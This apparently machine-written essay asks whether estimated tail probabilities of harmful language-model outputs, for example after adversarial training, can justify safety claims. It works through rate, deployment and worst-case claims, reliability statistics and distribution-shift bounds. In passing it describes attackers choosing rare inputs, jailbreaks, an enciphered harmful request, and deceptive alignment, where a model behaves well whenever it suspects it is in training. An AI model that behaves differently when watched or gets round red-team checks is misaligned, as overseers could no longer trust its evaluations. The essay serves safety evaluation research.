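# Whether estimated tail probabilities of harmful outputs can justify claims of safety under adversarial training

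## What is being estimated, and what is being claimed?

A language model produces text in response to an input, and developers increasingly use that text to control other software. Training makes harmful outputs rare but does not eliminate them. Once they are rare enough, developers learn little from ordinary testing, because a model that passes ten thousand test prompts may still fail once in ten million. Low probability estimation means estimating how likely such failures are with far fewer runs of the model than it would take to see one.

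Developers also work on failures directly through adversarial training, in which a red team of people or programs searches for inputs that cause harmful outputs, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do so. Afterward, the developer may know of no remaining failures and may estimate that the remaining probability of failure is, say, one in a billion. How well this estimate supports a claim of safety depends on exactly what it is a probability of and how strong the claim is.

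### The engineering assistant

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system M that receives a project description x and returns a suggested action M(x). Engineers want its help with many kinds of project, but it must never suggest an action that results in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and does not count a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, drew the line elsewhere. His example of an event that must not happen even once is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Someone therefore has to choose what counts as catastrophic before its probability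 can be estimated.

A catastrophe detector C puts the choice into practice. It takes an action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. It can be any procedure that a computer can run, including a second language model with a question about the first one's output. The last ingredient is an input distribution D, an explicit recipe for drawing project descriptions. The quantity of interest is then

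p(D) = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low probability estimation as the task of estimating this number for a given M, D and C when it is too small to estimate by random sampling. Sampling can only measure probabilities down to roughly one over the number of samples, so a billion runs give little information about probabilities far below one in a billion. Their experiments use very small models, and the "catastrophe" is a single arbitrary token (a word or word fragment). This setup let them check the estimates by brute force.

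The Alignment Research Center's example assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, that a useful assistant that never triggers C is feasible, and that the developer can run C during training but not on every output afterwards. The last assumption matters because a developer who could run C on every output would usually just block the bad actions. The assumption about C's accuracy is shaky, because the Center says that it does not currently know how to build such a detector. Any estimate of p(D) counts what C flags, so C's mistakes affect the estimate.

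Suppose now, with invented numbers, that only five project descriptions exist.

| Project description | Probability under D | Suggested action | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge over a stream | 0.6 | Sound plan | 0 |
| Pump for a village well | 0.3 | Sound plan | 0 |
| Garbled request for a shed | 0.0999999 | Useless, harmless plan | 0 |
| Pest control for a whole continent | 0.0000001 | Doomsday device | 1 |
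| The pest-control request in cipher | 0 | Doomsday device | 1 |

Average-case performance, taken here as the probability of a sound plan, is 0.9. Ordinary training tries to raise this figure, and the doomsday devices barely affect it. Tail behaviour is p(D), which is one in ten million, so a tester who draws a million descriptions has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting the pest-control request. Worst-case behaviour depends on whether any description leads to a failure, however improbable that description is, and here two do. If the developer finds the plain pest-control request and trains that failure away, p(D) falls to exactly zero. The worst case is as bad as before, because the request in cipher still leads to a failure, which p(D) doesn't count because D never produces that request.

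### Chance in the input and chance in the output

The table treats M as deterministic, as Wu and Hilton do by running their models at temperature 0, where a model always emits its most likely next token. Deployed models usually run with some randomness, so the same input can give a harmless answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. Let q(x) be the probability that C flags the output on a fixed input x.

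Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking a single answer per request can miss many harmful responses. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to get round the safety training, to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6 and 63.9 per cent.

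These figures depend on the automated judge that serves as C. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, would mark about 63 per cent of requests through errors alone. But the same judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its errors are probably much rarer than that, and most of the Llama result looks real.

The average is the same whether the randomness comes from the input or from the model. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, points out that one can treat the model's randomness as extra random bits supplied with the input. Then p(D) is the average of q(x) over inputs x drawn from D.

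Two models with the same p(D) can have very different worst cases. Suppose p(D) is one in a million for both, but in the first model a single input in a million fails every time, while in the second every input fails one time in a million. An attacker who finds the first model's bad input can reproduce the failure at will. An attacker facing the second model can only keep sampling, and a million attempts give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. The worst case over inputs is the largest value of q(x), the probability that input x produces a failure, which is 1 for the first model and one in a million for the second. The worst case over outputs covers any output the model could emit, however unlikely. Ordinary sampling gives every string of tokens some probability, so almost no sampled model could meet a requirement that failure be impossible. A worst-case claim about such a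 model therefore needs a stated threshold for q(x).

### Adversarial training as two opposed optimisations

Christiano describes adversarial training as a game. An agent A acts, and an adversary B plays the part of A's environment. If the resulting record of observations and actions is catastrophic, B earns a reward of +1 and A receives −1, and both learn from the result. After B has failed to win a set number of games in a row, A goes on to a real episode. In the notation above, the red team looks for inputs that make p as large as possible and training then changes the model to make p small again:

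minimise over models M the maximum over D in R of p(D),

where R is the collection of input distributions that the red team is able to produce.

Christiano argued that the procedure would work if R contained every possible environment, because searching them all and retraining after each catastrophe must eventually produce a competent learner that causes no catastrophes. That search is exponentially large, so in practice B is a feasible approximation to it. The hope is that if B cannot cause a catastrophe, the real environment cannot either. He did not think the method could work on its own. Users may enter inputs the red team never considered, attackers may put more resources into the search than the developer did, and a model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training (deceptive alignment).

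The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a distribution over inputs and estimating the probability that an input drawn from it causes a failure. A red team that finds no failures may still have had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one, and low probability estimation would in principle recover that number. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate without having found a concrete failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that for methods that work by finding failures and reweighting them, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Any gain over adversarial training has to come from estimates that do not depend on finding a failure.

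The statistical half of this programme began in computer vision. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimated how probable it is, under a model of the inputs, that a network violates a required property. Earlier verification research had asked whether any input does so, and a probability of zero is the counterpart of formal verification. They studied image classifiers and a network that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. This line of work continues and has had a standard benchmark, *PRBench*, since 2025. In AI safety, researchers were concerned about single failures before they tried to measure how probable such failures were. At Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took up Christiano's problem experimentally in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They adversarially trained a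 filter to keep injuries out of machine-written stories, and noted that very low failure rates are hard to measure. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center studied how to measure such rates and cited Webb's group as a forerunner. Work on whole answers from full-sized language models followed within two years.

### Three claims of increasing strength

A **rate claim** is about the specified distribution and nothing else:

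p(D) ≤ ε.

It requires that the estimate be accurate and that C recognise harm. Nothing in it refers to users.

A **deployment claim** is about a stated amount of real use. Let D* be the deployment distribution, the inputs the model will actually meet, and let x₁, …, xₙ be n draws from it. The claim is

Pr[C(M(xᵢ)) = 1 for at least one i from 1 to n] ≤ δ.

If D* is the same as D and the draws are independent, the left-hand side equals 1 − (1 − p(D))ⁿ, which is at most n × p(D), so a rate claim with ε = δ/n is enough. The new premise is that D* matches D. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test can narrow the gap but cannot account for changes over time. Their misuse forecasts also concern adversaries who do not adapt, whereas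 a real attacker may well rewrite a request after each refusal, making the draws dependent.

The volume of use matters even when the distributions match. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which gives one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 per cent. In a footnote, they treat this probability as roughly equal to the expected number of harmful outputs, which holds only when the expected number is well below one. To keep the chance of any harmful output over a year of such traffic below 1 per cent, p(D*) would have to be under about 3 in 100 billion.

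A **worst-case claim** drops the probabilities of inputs altogether. For a stated set of inputs S and a threshold τ, it reads

q(x) ≤ τ for every x in S.

When τ = 0, the claim is that no input in S ever causes a failure. An average cannot establish this, because an input that D produces less often than ε could fail every time and the rate claim would still be true. The developer needs a premise that covers each member of S: an exhaustive search, a proof, or an argument that the red team would have found any exception. If S includes everything that users can send and τ is at most δ/n, the deployment claim follows however users behave, even if they attack adaptively, but the deployment claim does not imply the claim about S.

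S also has to be a sensible set. Christiano counts a record as catastrophic only if the agent's observations were plausible, and he assumes that some way of acting avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Without such restrictions, a worst-case claim may be impossible for any model to satisfy. The maximum over a sample is also easily mistaken for a worst case. Jones and colleagues use "worst-query risk" to mean the largest q(x) among n queries drawn from a distribution. This is useful for a deployment claim, but it does not cover queries outside the sample.

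### Why people disagree about the number

Webb and colleagues argue for measuring failure rates using the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly misclassify something, and it will probably be too large to verify formally, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to release it. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer needs to know whether the probability of a violation is below that level. Other evidence does not easily replace this probability. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, measured progress partly by the time people needed to find a new failure. That time indicates how much effort an attacker needs, but it does not convert into a probability that a developer could weigh against the size of the harm.

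The opposing intuition is that an adversary does not sample from anyone's distribution. Someone who knows the enciphered request in the table will send it, however improbable it is under D. A listener at Hilton's talk asked why, if the main worry is a change of distribution, the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one. Hilton answered that estimation generalises adversarial training, which has the same problem because it too depends on someone coming up with plausible situations. He was not sure that this was a very good answer. It seems to show that estimation need be no worse off than a red team, but it gives no reason to think that an estimate made on one distribution holds on the other.

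Part of the disagreement is about how to use the estimated probability. Webb's group want to compare it with an acceptable risk, so its size matters and D has to resemble real conditions. Hilton is interested in tiny probabilities mainly because they can become much larger when the distribution changes. He would deliberately choose a wide D, hoping that it gives some weight to the situations nobody can construct. A nonzero estimate would then indicate that a dangerous region exists, but the figure may have little to do with how often users will reach that region.

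In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) consider training against the worst case too conservative and ask instead for robustness to most perturbations of an input, a standard between average-case and worst-case robustness. However, "most" is measured under a chosen distribution of perturbations, and an attacker can still search the remaining perturbations for one that causes a failure.

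## When would a known failure probability settle a deployment decision?

Suppose a developer knows the failure probability p exactly, and the inputs users send follow the distribution for which p is defined. No developer of a language model is in this position, but the case is useful because any difficulty that remains in it will also affect a developer who has only an estimate.

### From one use to a billion a day

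If uses are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the formula already used for the deployment claim:

Pr[at least one failure in n uses] = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation is good when p is small and n is large. The expected number of failures is np. Butler and Finelli derived the same formula at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for programs such as digital flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

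If each use has a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁹ and there are n = 10⁹ uses a day, the developer should expect np = 1 failure a day on average, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If the developer wants at most a 10 per cent chance of any failure over 10¹² uses, a little under three years of this traffic, then setting 1 − e^(−np) equal to 0.1 gives np ≈ 0.105, so p can be at most about 10⁻¹³. At the original 10⁻⁹, the developer should expect about a thousand failures over the same period. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* makes the general point that, at the scale on which people use these models, events that nobody observed in development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

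Civil aviation has a target with the same figure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give it as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, and note that it excludes software faults. For one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, they put the resulting chance of at least one such failure at about 10 per cent, which they do not consider an unreasonable requirement. That implies about 100 million flight hours. A model used a billion times a day reaches 100 million uses in under two and a half hours, so one in a billion per use would be a much weaker standard for the model than one in a billion per hour is for the aircraft.

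### Harm, benefit and the alternative

The developer also has to compare the chance of failure with the harm a failure does and the value of the uses that go well. Let b be the benefit of one use over the best alternative to deploying, and let L be the loss from one failure. If the alternative never causes such failures, and losses simply add up, deployment is worthwhile when b is greater than pL, or

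p < b/L.

The volume n has dropped out, because benefits and losses both grow in proportion to it.

Some invented figures show when p matters. Suppose each use of a coding assistant is worth one cent more than the alternative, and a failure destroys a company's records at a cost of $10 million. The threshold b/L is 10⁻⁹. At a billion uses a day, the benefit is $10 million a day. The expected loss is $1 million a day if p is 10⁻¹⁰ and $100 million if p is 10⁻⁸, so the developer should deploy in the first case but not the second. If a failure instead helps someone start an epidemic, with a loss of $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 10⁻¹⁵. Learning that p is 10⁻¹³ rather than 10⁻⁹ would mean the model is much less likely to fail, but it would not change the decision, because both values are above the threshold.

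A precise estimate of p can also be unnecessary when the alternative to deployment may itself fail. If the alternative fails with probability p₀, only the difference between the two probabilities matters, and the condition becomes (p − p₀)L < b. Suppose a model already in service fails once in a million uses and must stay in service unless it is replaced, and a proposed replacement is equally useful. Any p below one in a million favours the replacement, whether p is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹². Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a proposed application of this kind, because human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would in many cases reduce the risk.

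Expected loss is a poor guide when a single failure is intolerable, as with the doomsday device in the engineering example. A developer who considers one failure intolerable needs a deployment claim, which caps the chance of any failure at δ. The volume of use then matters again, so a failure rate acceptable for a small trial may be unacceptable for a popular product.

### Failures that arrive together

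The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that failures are independent. Safety engineers have long had reasons to doubt this, and Salako and Zhao (2022) review two of them in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A program's inputs often follow a path, and a path that enters a region where the program fails tends to stay there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Copies of a single language model also share the same weights, so a web page that triggers a failure in one copy may do so in every copy that reads it that day.

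Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a trigger appears on one day in a thousand and causes 1,000 failures among that day's billion uses. The average failure probability per use is still 10⁻⁹, and the expected number of failures is still one a day. But the chance of at least one failure is 0.1 per cent on a given day, compared with 63 per cent under independence, and about 31 per cent over a year.

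The effect of clustering depends on the harm. If losses add up, clustering doesn't change the expected loss. If even one failure is intolerable, clustering helps. The chance of at least one failure is at most np however the failures are related, so requiring p to be at most δ/n is still sufficient. Clustering is worse if the harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example because a thousand simultaneous failures overwhelm the people who would have dealt with one.

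Clustering also weakens testing. If failures were independent, the developer would expect about 30 in a 30-day trial at full volume and would almost certainly see some. With the clustered trigger, the chance of seeing none is 97 per cent, because the trial's 30 billion uses provide only 30 independent chances to meet the trigger.

Correlation matters again if the developer uses a second copy of the model as a safeguard, so that harm occurs only when both copies fail on the same input. Recall that q(x) is the probability of failure on input x, and that p is its average. If the two copies sample their outputs separately, the chance that both fail is the average of q(x)², which equals

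p² + the variance of q(x) across inputs.

The first model compared earlier fails one time in a million on every input, so its failure probability has zero variance across inputs, and two copies of it fail together once in 10¹² uses. The other model always fails on one input in a million, so two copies fail together once in a million uses and adding the second copy gives no protection. The developer therefore cannot work out from p alone, even if it is known exactly, how much the safeguard reduces the risk of failure.

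Engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run a second. If the versions fail independently, the system's probability of failing in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Two copies of one model are less likely to differ than two programs written by separate teams.

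### What a clean test record establishes

So far the developer has known p. Ordinary testing means drawing n inputs from the specified distribution, running the model on each and counting the failures. Suppose there are none. A model with failure probability p would produce this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject any p for which that probability is below 5 per cent, and the borderline value satisfies

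(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The **rule of three** therefore states that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

Three billion clean trials are therefore enough to support a bound of 10⁻⁹. To support the 10⁻¹³ that the developer needed for 10¹² uses, the tester would have to run about 3 × 10¹³ trials, or 82 years of traffic at a billion uses a day. That is about thirty test runs for every use. The ratio is the same for a deployment of any size, because bounding the chance of any failure at δ with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/δ clean test runs per use. Even if each run cost only a hundredth of a cent, the test would cost $3 billion. Low probability estimation is an attempt to avoid this cost.

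*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent means only that, if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound, which would require some view of the likely rates before the test.

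The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, where the alternative to deployment is human driving, which has a measured failure rate. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident roughly once in 100 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) calculates that an autonomous car would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does better, and contrasts this with the 20 million that Waymo then claimed. The 275 million figure comes from applying the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and it assumes that no fatal accident occurs during the test.

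### The argument from safety-critical software

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot establish very high software reliability by statistical testing. They considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one unit until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 units at once until the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

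Language models are easier to copy than flight computers, so more tests can run in parallel and elapsed time is less of an obstacle. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second. Testing that system to the same standard would take only 16 days. They set the case aside because real-time systems receive inputs too quickly. A language model with a billion uses a day has the same problem, since each day of deployment gives it as many chances to fail as a billion tests would.

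One response is to fix each failure as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. This resembles adversarial training, except that the failures appear during random operation rather than through a deliberate search. Butler and Finelli applied it to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the aviation-style requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

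Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less risk. In their data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so a long failure-free run before a repair is weak evidence about the repaired program, which needs a long run of its own. The same concern applies to retraining a neural network, perhaps more strongly, because training can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure.

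They also give a Bayesian result, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution that the evidence updates. An observer who starts with no information and sees t₀ hours of failure-free operation should give probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

to a further t hours without failure. After a thousand clean hours, the chance of another thousand is only one half. To make 10⁹ hours the median time to failure, the observer needs 10⁹ clean hours. Stronger prior beliefs reduce the requirement, but an observer who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants a median of a million, must essentially believe in the million from the start.

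Some engineers took this as a reason to drop numerical targets for software, while others used it to defend certifying aircraft software by the quality of its development process. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted neither conclusion. They wrote that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, only a way to work out how much evidence a given claim would need. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but there was now doubt about whether the test equipment and the "oracle" that recognises failures could be trusted. For a language model, the oracle is the catastrophe detector C. They thought that where the evidence falls short, society should decide openly whether to accept the remaining risk, without overstating the technical evidence.

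*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about the failure rate, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment with high confidence.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The usual reply is that assessors always have evidence besides testing. They may have verified part of the design, or may know how often similar systems turned out well. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with a failure-free test record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody knows enough to specify one fully, so parts of it have to be invented, and when testing finds no failures, those parts can largely determine the result.

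**Conservative Bayesian inference** asks the assessor for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal g. Many complete priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence that the rate meets the required bound u, where u is larger than g. For a clean record, that prior puts all of θ exactly at g, the acceptable rate that a clean record supports least. It puts the rest just above u, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass the test. After n clean trials, the odds that the bound holds are then

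θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(u − g)), approximately.

Take u to be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per mile and g to be a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident of the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the exponential has to supply a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares the same figure of 69 million with the classical 275 million. Other starting points give:

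| Prior confidence that the rate is at most g | Clean miles needed for 95 per cent confidence in u |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 75 per cent | 171 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | none |

An assessor who starts out undecided has to test almost as much as the rule of three requires, while one who is already 95 per cent confident does not need to test, so any reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior. For the language model with a required failure probability of 10⁻¹³, 90 per cent prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹⁵ would cut the test from 3 × 10¹³ runs to about 7.5 × 10¹², which is still more than seven times the planned deployment. It is also unclear where that confidence would come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional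 means but cannot yet verify machine-learned components that way.

A convenient prior can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many clean runs would justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, they needed 4,602. When they kept only three facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to 46,861. They accept that claims of ultra-high reliability will depend strongly on the prior, and see the open problem as finding situations where someone can justify the prior.

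A developer can also deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that sets the pace of a staged deployment using a conservative bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Exposure is kept low while there is little confidence in the system, and safe operation then supports a larger stage. For a language model, this would keep n small at first. The method suits failures that the developer can survive and learn from, but it helps less when the first failure would be a catastrophe.

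All of these calculations treat the test runs as independent, but Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this. In their example, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. If the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that outcomes are positively correlated, failure-free tests first raise confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound and eventually lower it. A very long run of successes may mean that the program is reliable, but it may also mean that the test cases were unrepresentatively easy or that the oracle was missing failures.

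Confidence does not collapse in this way if the program might be entirely free of faults, but it may still level off below certainty, at about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is now the prior probability that there are no faults and φ is the prior probability of positive correlation. With θ at 70 per cent and φ at 10 per cent, the ceiling is 87.5 per cent. More clean tests of the same kind cannot raise this ceiling, so the assessor needs other evidence to tell whether the successes come from a faultless program or from positive correlation.

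## Does a small probability on one distribution limit the risk on another?

To turn a rate claim into a deployment claim, a developer has to know what p(D) implies about p(D*), the failure probability in real use. That depends on how D and D* differ, especially on the inputs that cause failures.

### The density-ratio bound

For each input x, let

w(x) = D*(x) / D(x)

be the density ratio, which is how many times more likely x is in deployment than under the specified distribution. Suppose w(x) never exceeds some number r. With q(x) again standing for the probability that the model fails on x, and each sum running over all inputs,

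p(D*) = Σ D*(x) q(x) = Σ w(x) D(x) q(x) ≤ r × Σ D(x) q(x) = r × p(D).

The deployment failure probability is therefore at most r times the estimated probability. If p(D) is 10⁻⁹ and no input is more than a million times as common in deployment as under D, then p(D*) is at most 10⁻³. At a billion uses a day, that bound would still allow a million failures a day. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves the same inequality in one line, as the limiting case of a family of bounds that includes one of the weaker bounds below.

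A developer who knows only r cannot improve on this bound, because the two sides are equal when every failing input has a ratio of exactly r. The middle of the calculation also gives an exact statement:

p(D*) = p(D) × the average of w(x) over the failures that D produces.

The ratio of an input's probability in deployment to its probability in testing matters only for inputs on which the model fails. Suppose a model makes a rare error equally often in every language, and deployment brings more French speakers than the developer expected. The ratio averages about one over the failures, so the estimate from testing remains nearly accurate in deployment. The estimate does not hold for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. People send them because they work, so the ratio is largest where the model fails. A developer who has never seen a failure has little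 basis for deciding which case applies.

### Why nobody knows r

To find r, the developer would need to know the probability of every input under both distributions, including inputs that have never appeared in a sample from either. An input with probability 10⁻²⁰ under D and 10⁻¹⁰ in deployment has a ratio of ten billion, but it would probably not appear in a log of a billion real queries.

Long inputs make this worse because the per-token ratios multiply. If each token can be twice as likely in deployment as under D, the ratio for the whole input can reach about a million after 20 tokens. With tokens only 10 per cent more likely, it can reach about 10⁴¹ after 1,000 tokens. When D cannot produce an input at all, as with the enciphered pest-control request in the engineering example, the ratio is infinite. News events and new file formats regularly produce such inputs.

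A model that acts over many steps also helps create its own inputs, since it reads its earlier outputs and the results of the programs it calls. Retraining the model therefore changes its deployment distribution. A listener at Hilton's talk objected that realistic threats would be interactive in this way and much more complex than a single input that triggers a bad output. Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to cover long runs that include sampling and calls to other programs.

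There is no limit on r when an attacker can choose the input. If the attacker always sends x₀, then D* gives x₀ probability 1 and r is 1/D(x₀). If D produces x₀ with probability 10⁻³⁰ and p(D) is 10⁻⁹, the bound r × p(D) is 10²¹, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1.

The developer can do a little better by allowing exceptions. For any threshold γ,

p(D*) ≤ γ × p(D) + the share of deployment inputs with w(x) above γ.

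The first term covers inputs whose probability ratio is below the threshold γ, and the second counts every other input as a failure. Information theorists call this bound the strong converse lemma. If γ is a million, 99.9 per cent of deployment inputs have ratios below it, and p(D) is 10⁻⁹, the bound is 0.1 per cent plus 0.1 per cent. Reducing p(D) to 10⁻¹⁵ removes almost all of the first term but does not change the second. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) improves the second term by accounting for how far the ratios exceed γ, but the improved term does not shrink with p(D) either. If one query in a thousand comes from an attacker whose inputs are extremely rare under D, the bound stays near one in a thousand however small the estimate of p(D) is.

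### Bounds from average differences

A developer might know an average of the density ratio without knowing its maximum. The **chi-squared divergence**, written χ², is the average of w(x) over deployment inputs, minus one. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, give the bound

p(D*) ≤ √((1 + χ²) × p(D)).

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. p(D*) is the average of w(x) × q(x) under D. The average of w(x)² under D is 1 + χ², and the average of q(x)² is at most p(D) because q(x) never exceeds 1, so p(D*) is at most √((1 + χ²) × p(D)). If w(x) averages a thousand over deployment inputs, which makes 1 + χ² a thousand, and p(D) is 10⁻⁹, then p(D*) is at most 0.1 per cent. Because of the square root, a hundredfold reduction in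 p(D) lowers the bound only tenfold.

The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** K is the average of ln w(x) over deployment inputs, in units called nats. To get a bound from it, replace each input by a single fact, whether or not the model failed on it. Discarding information cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so K is at least the divergence between the two failure probabilities. Writing p for p(D) and P for p(D*),

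K ≥ P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

The terms P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) always add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − P) ln(1 − p) is never negative. That leaves K ≥ P ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

P ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

With p at 10⁻⁹ and K at 10 nats, the right-hand side is 10.69/20.72, or about 52 per cent. Liu and colleagues show that comparing the two distributions this way gives the best bound obtainable from the divergence. A deployment distribution that puts 52 per cent of its probability on failing inputs, and otherwise keeps the proportions of D, has a divergence of almost exactly 10 nats. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent at the same K, the developer would need a p of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴.

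Even a small divergence allows a large increase in the failure probability. When K = 0.01, the full inequality allows a rise from one in a billion to about eight in ten thousand. Moving a small share s of the inputs onto failing ones adds only about s × ln(s/p) nats to K, because K is an average and the other inputs hardly change. A developer who monitored the average difference between test inputs and real inputs could easily miss such a change.

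The three bounds use the maximum, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean (e^K) of the density ratio. The table gives the limit each bound places on p(D*) when the quantity it uses is one million.

| What equals one million | Limit if p(D) = 10⁻⁹ | Limit if p(D) = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 0.1 per cent | One in a billion |
| Arithmetic mean over deployment inputs | 3.2 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
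| Geometric mean over deployment inputs | 70 per cent | 42 per cent |

A smaller estimate of p(D) lowers the limit by the same factor only when the limit uses the maximum. When it uses the geometric mean, making p(D) a million times smaller lowers the limit by less than half.

Ten nats is also a small divergence for text. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) compared the chat model Llama 2 13B with a copy trained to be disagreeable and measured a divergence of about 20 nats per sentence. They compared two models' outputs, not two populations of users, but the result suggests that divergence builds up quickly between texts that differ in character.

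If the developer could calculate w(x) for each sampled input, they could instead sample from D and reweight the results to match D*. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about e^K samples, which is 22,000 when K is 10 nats and 485 million when K is 20. But 22,000 samples from D would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-billion failure, so there would be no failures to reweight.

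### From an average to a single input

An input x contributes D(x) × q(x) to p(D), so

q(x) ≤ p(D) / D(x).

A small p(D) limits the model's failure rate on common inputs. If D produces a certain question once in a million draws and p(D) is 10⁻⁹, the model fails on that question at most one time in a thousand. A tail probability can therefore support a worst-case claim about a set of inputs if D produces each of them often, such as the few hundred requests that a menu allows. But the developer could also test every input in such a small set directly.

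For a deterministic model, q(x) is either 0 or 1, so a single failing input adds its whole probability to p(D). If p(D) is smaller than the probability of the least likely input in a set S, no input in S causes a failure. Under this condition, a tail probability implies a worst-case claim with a threshold of zero.

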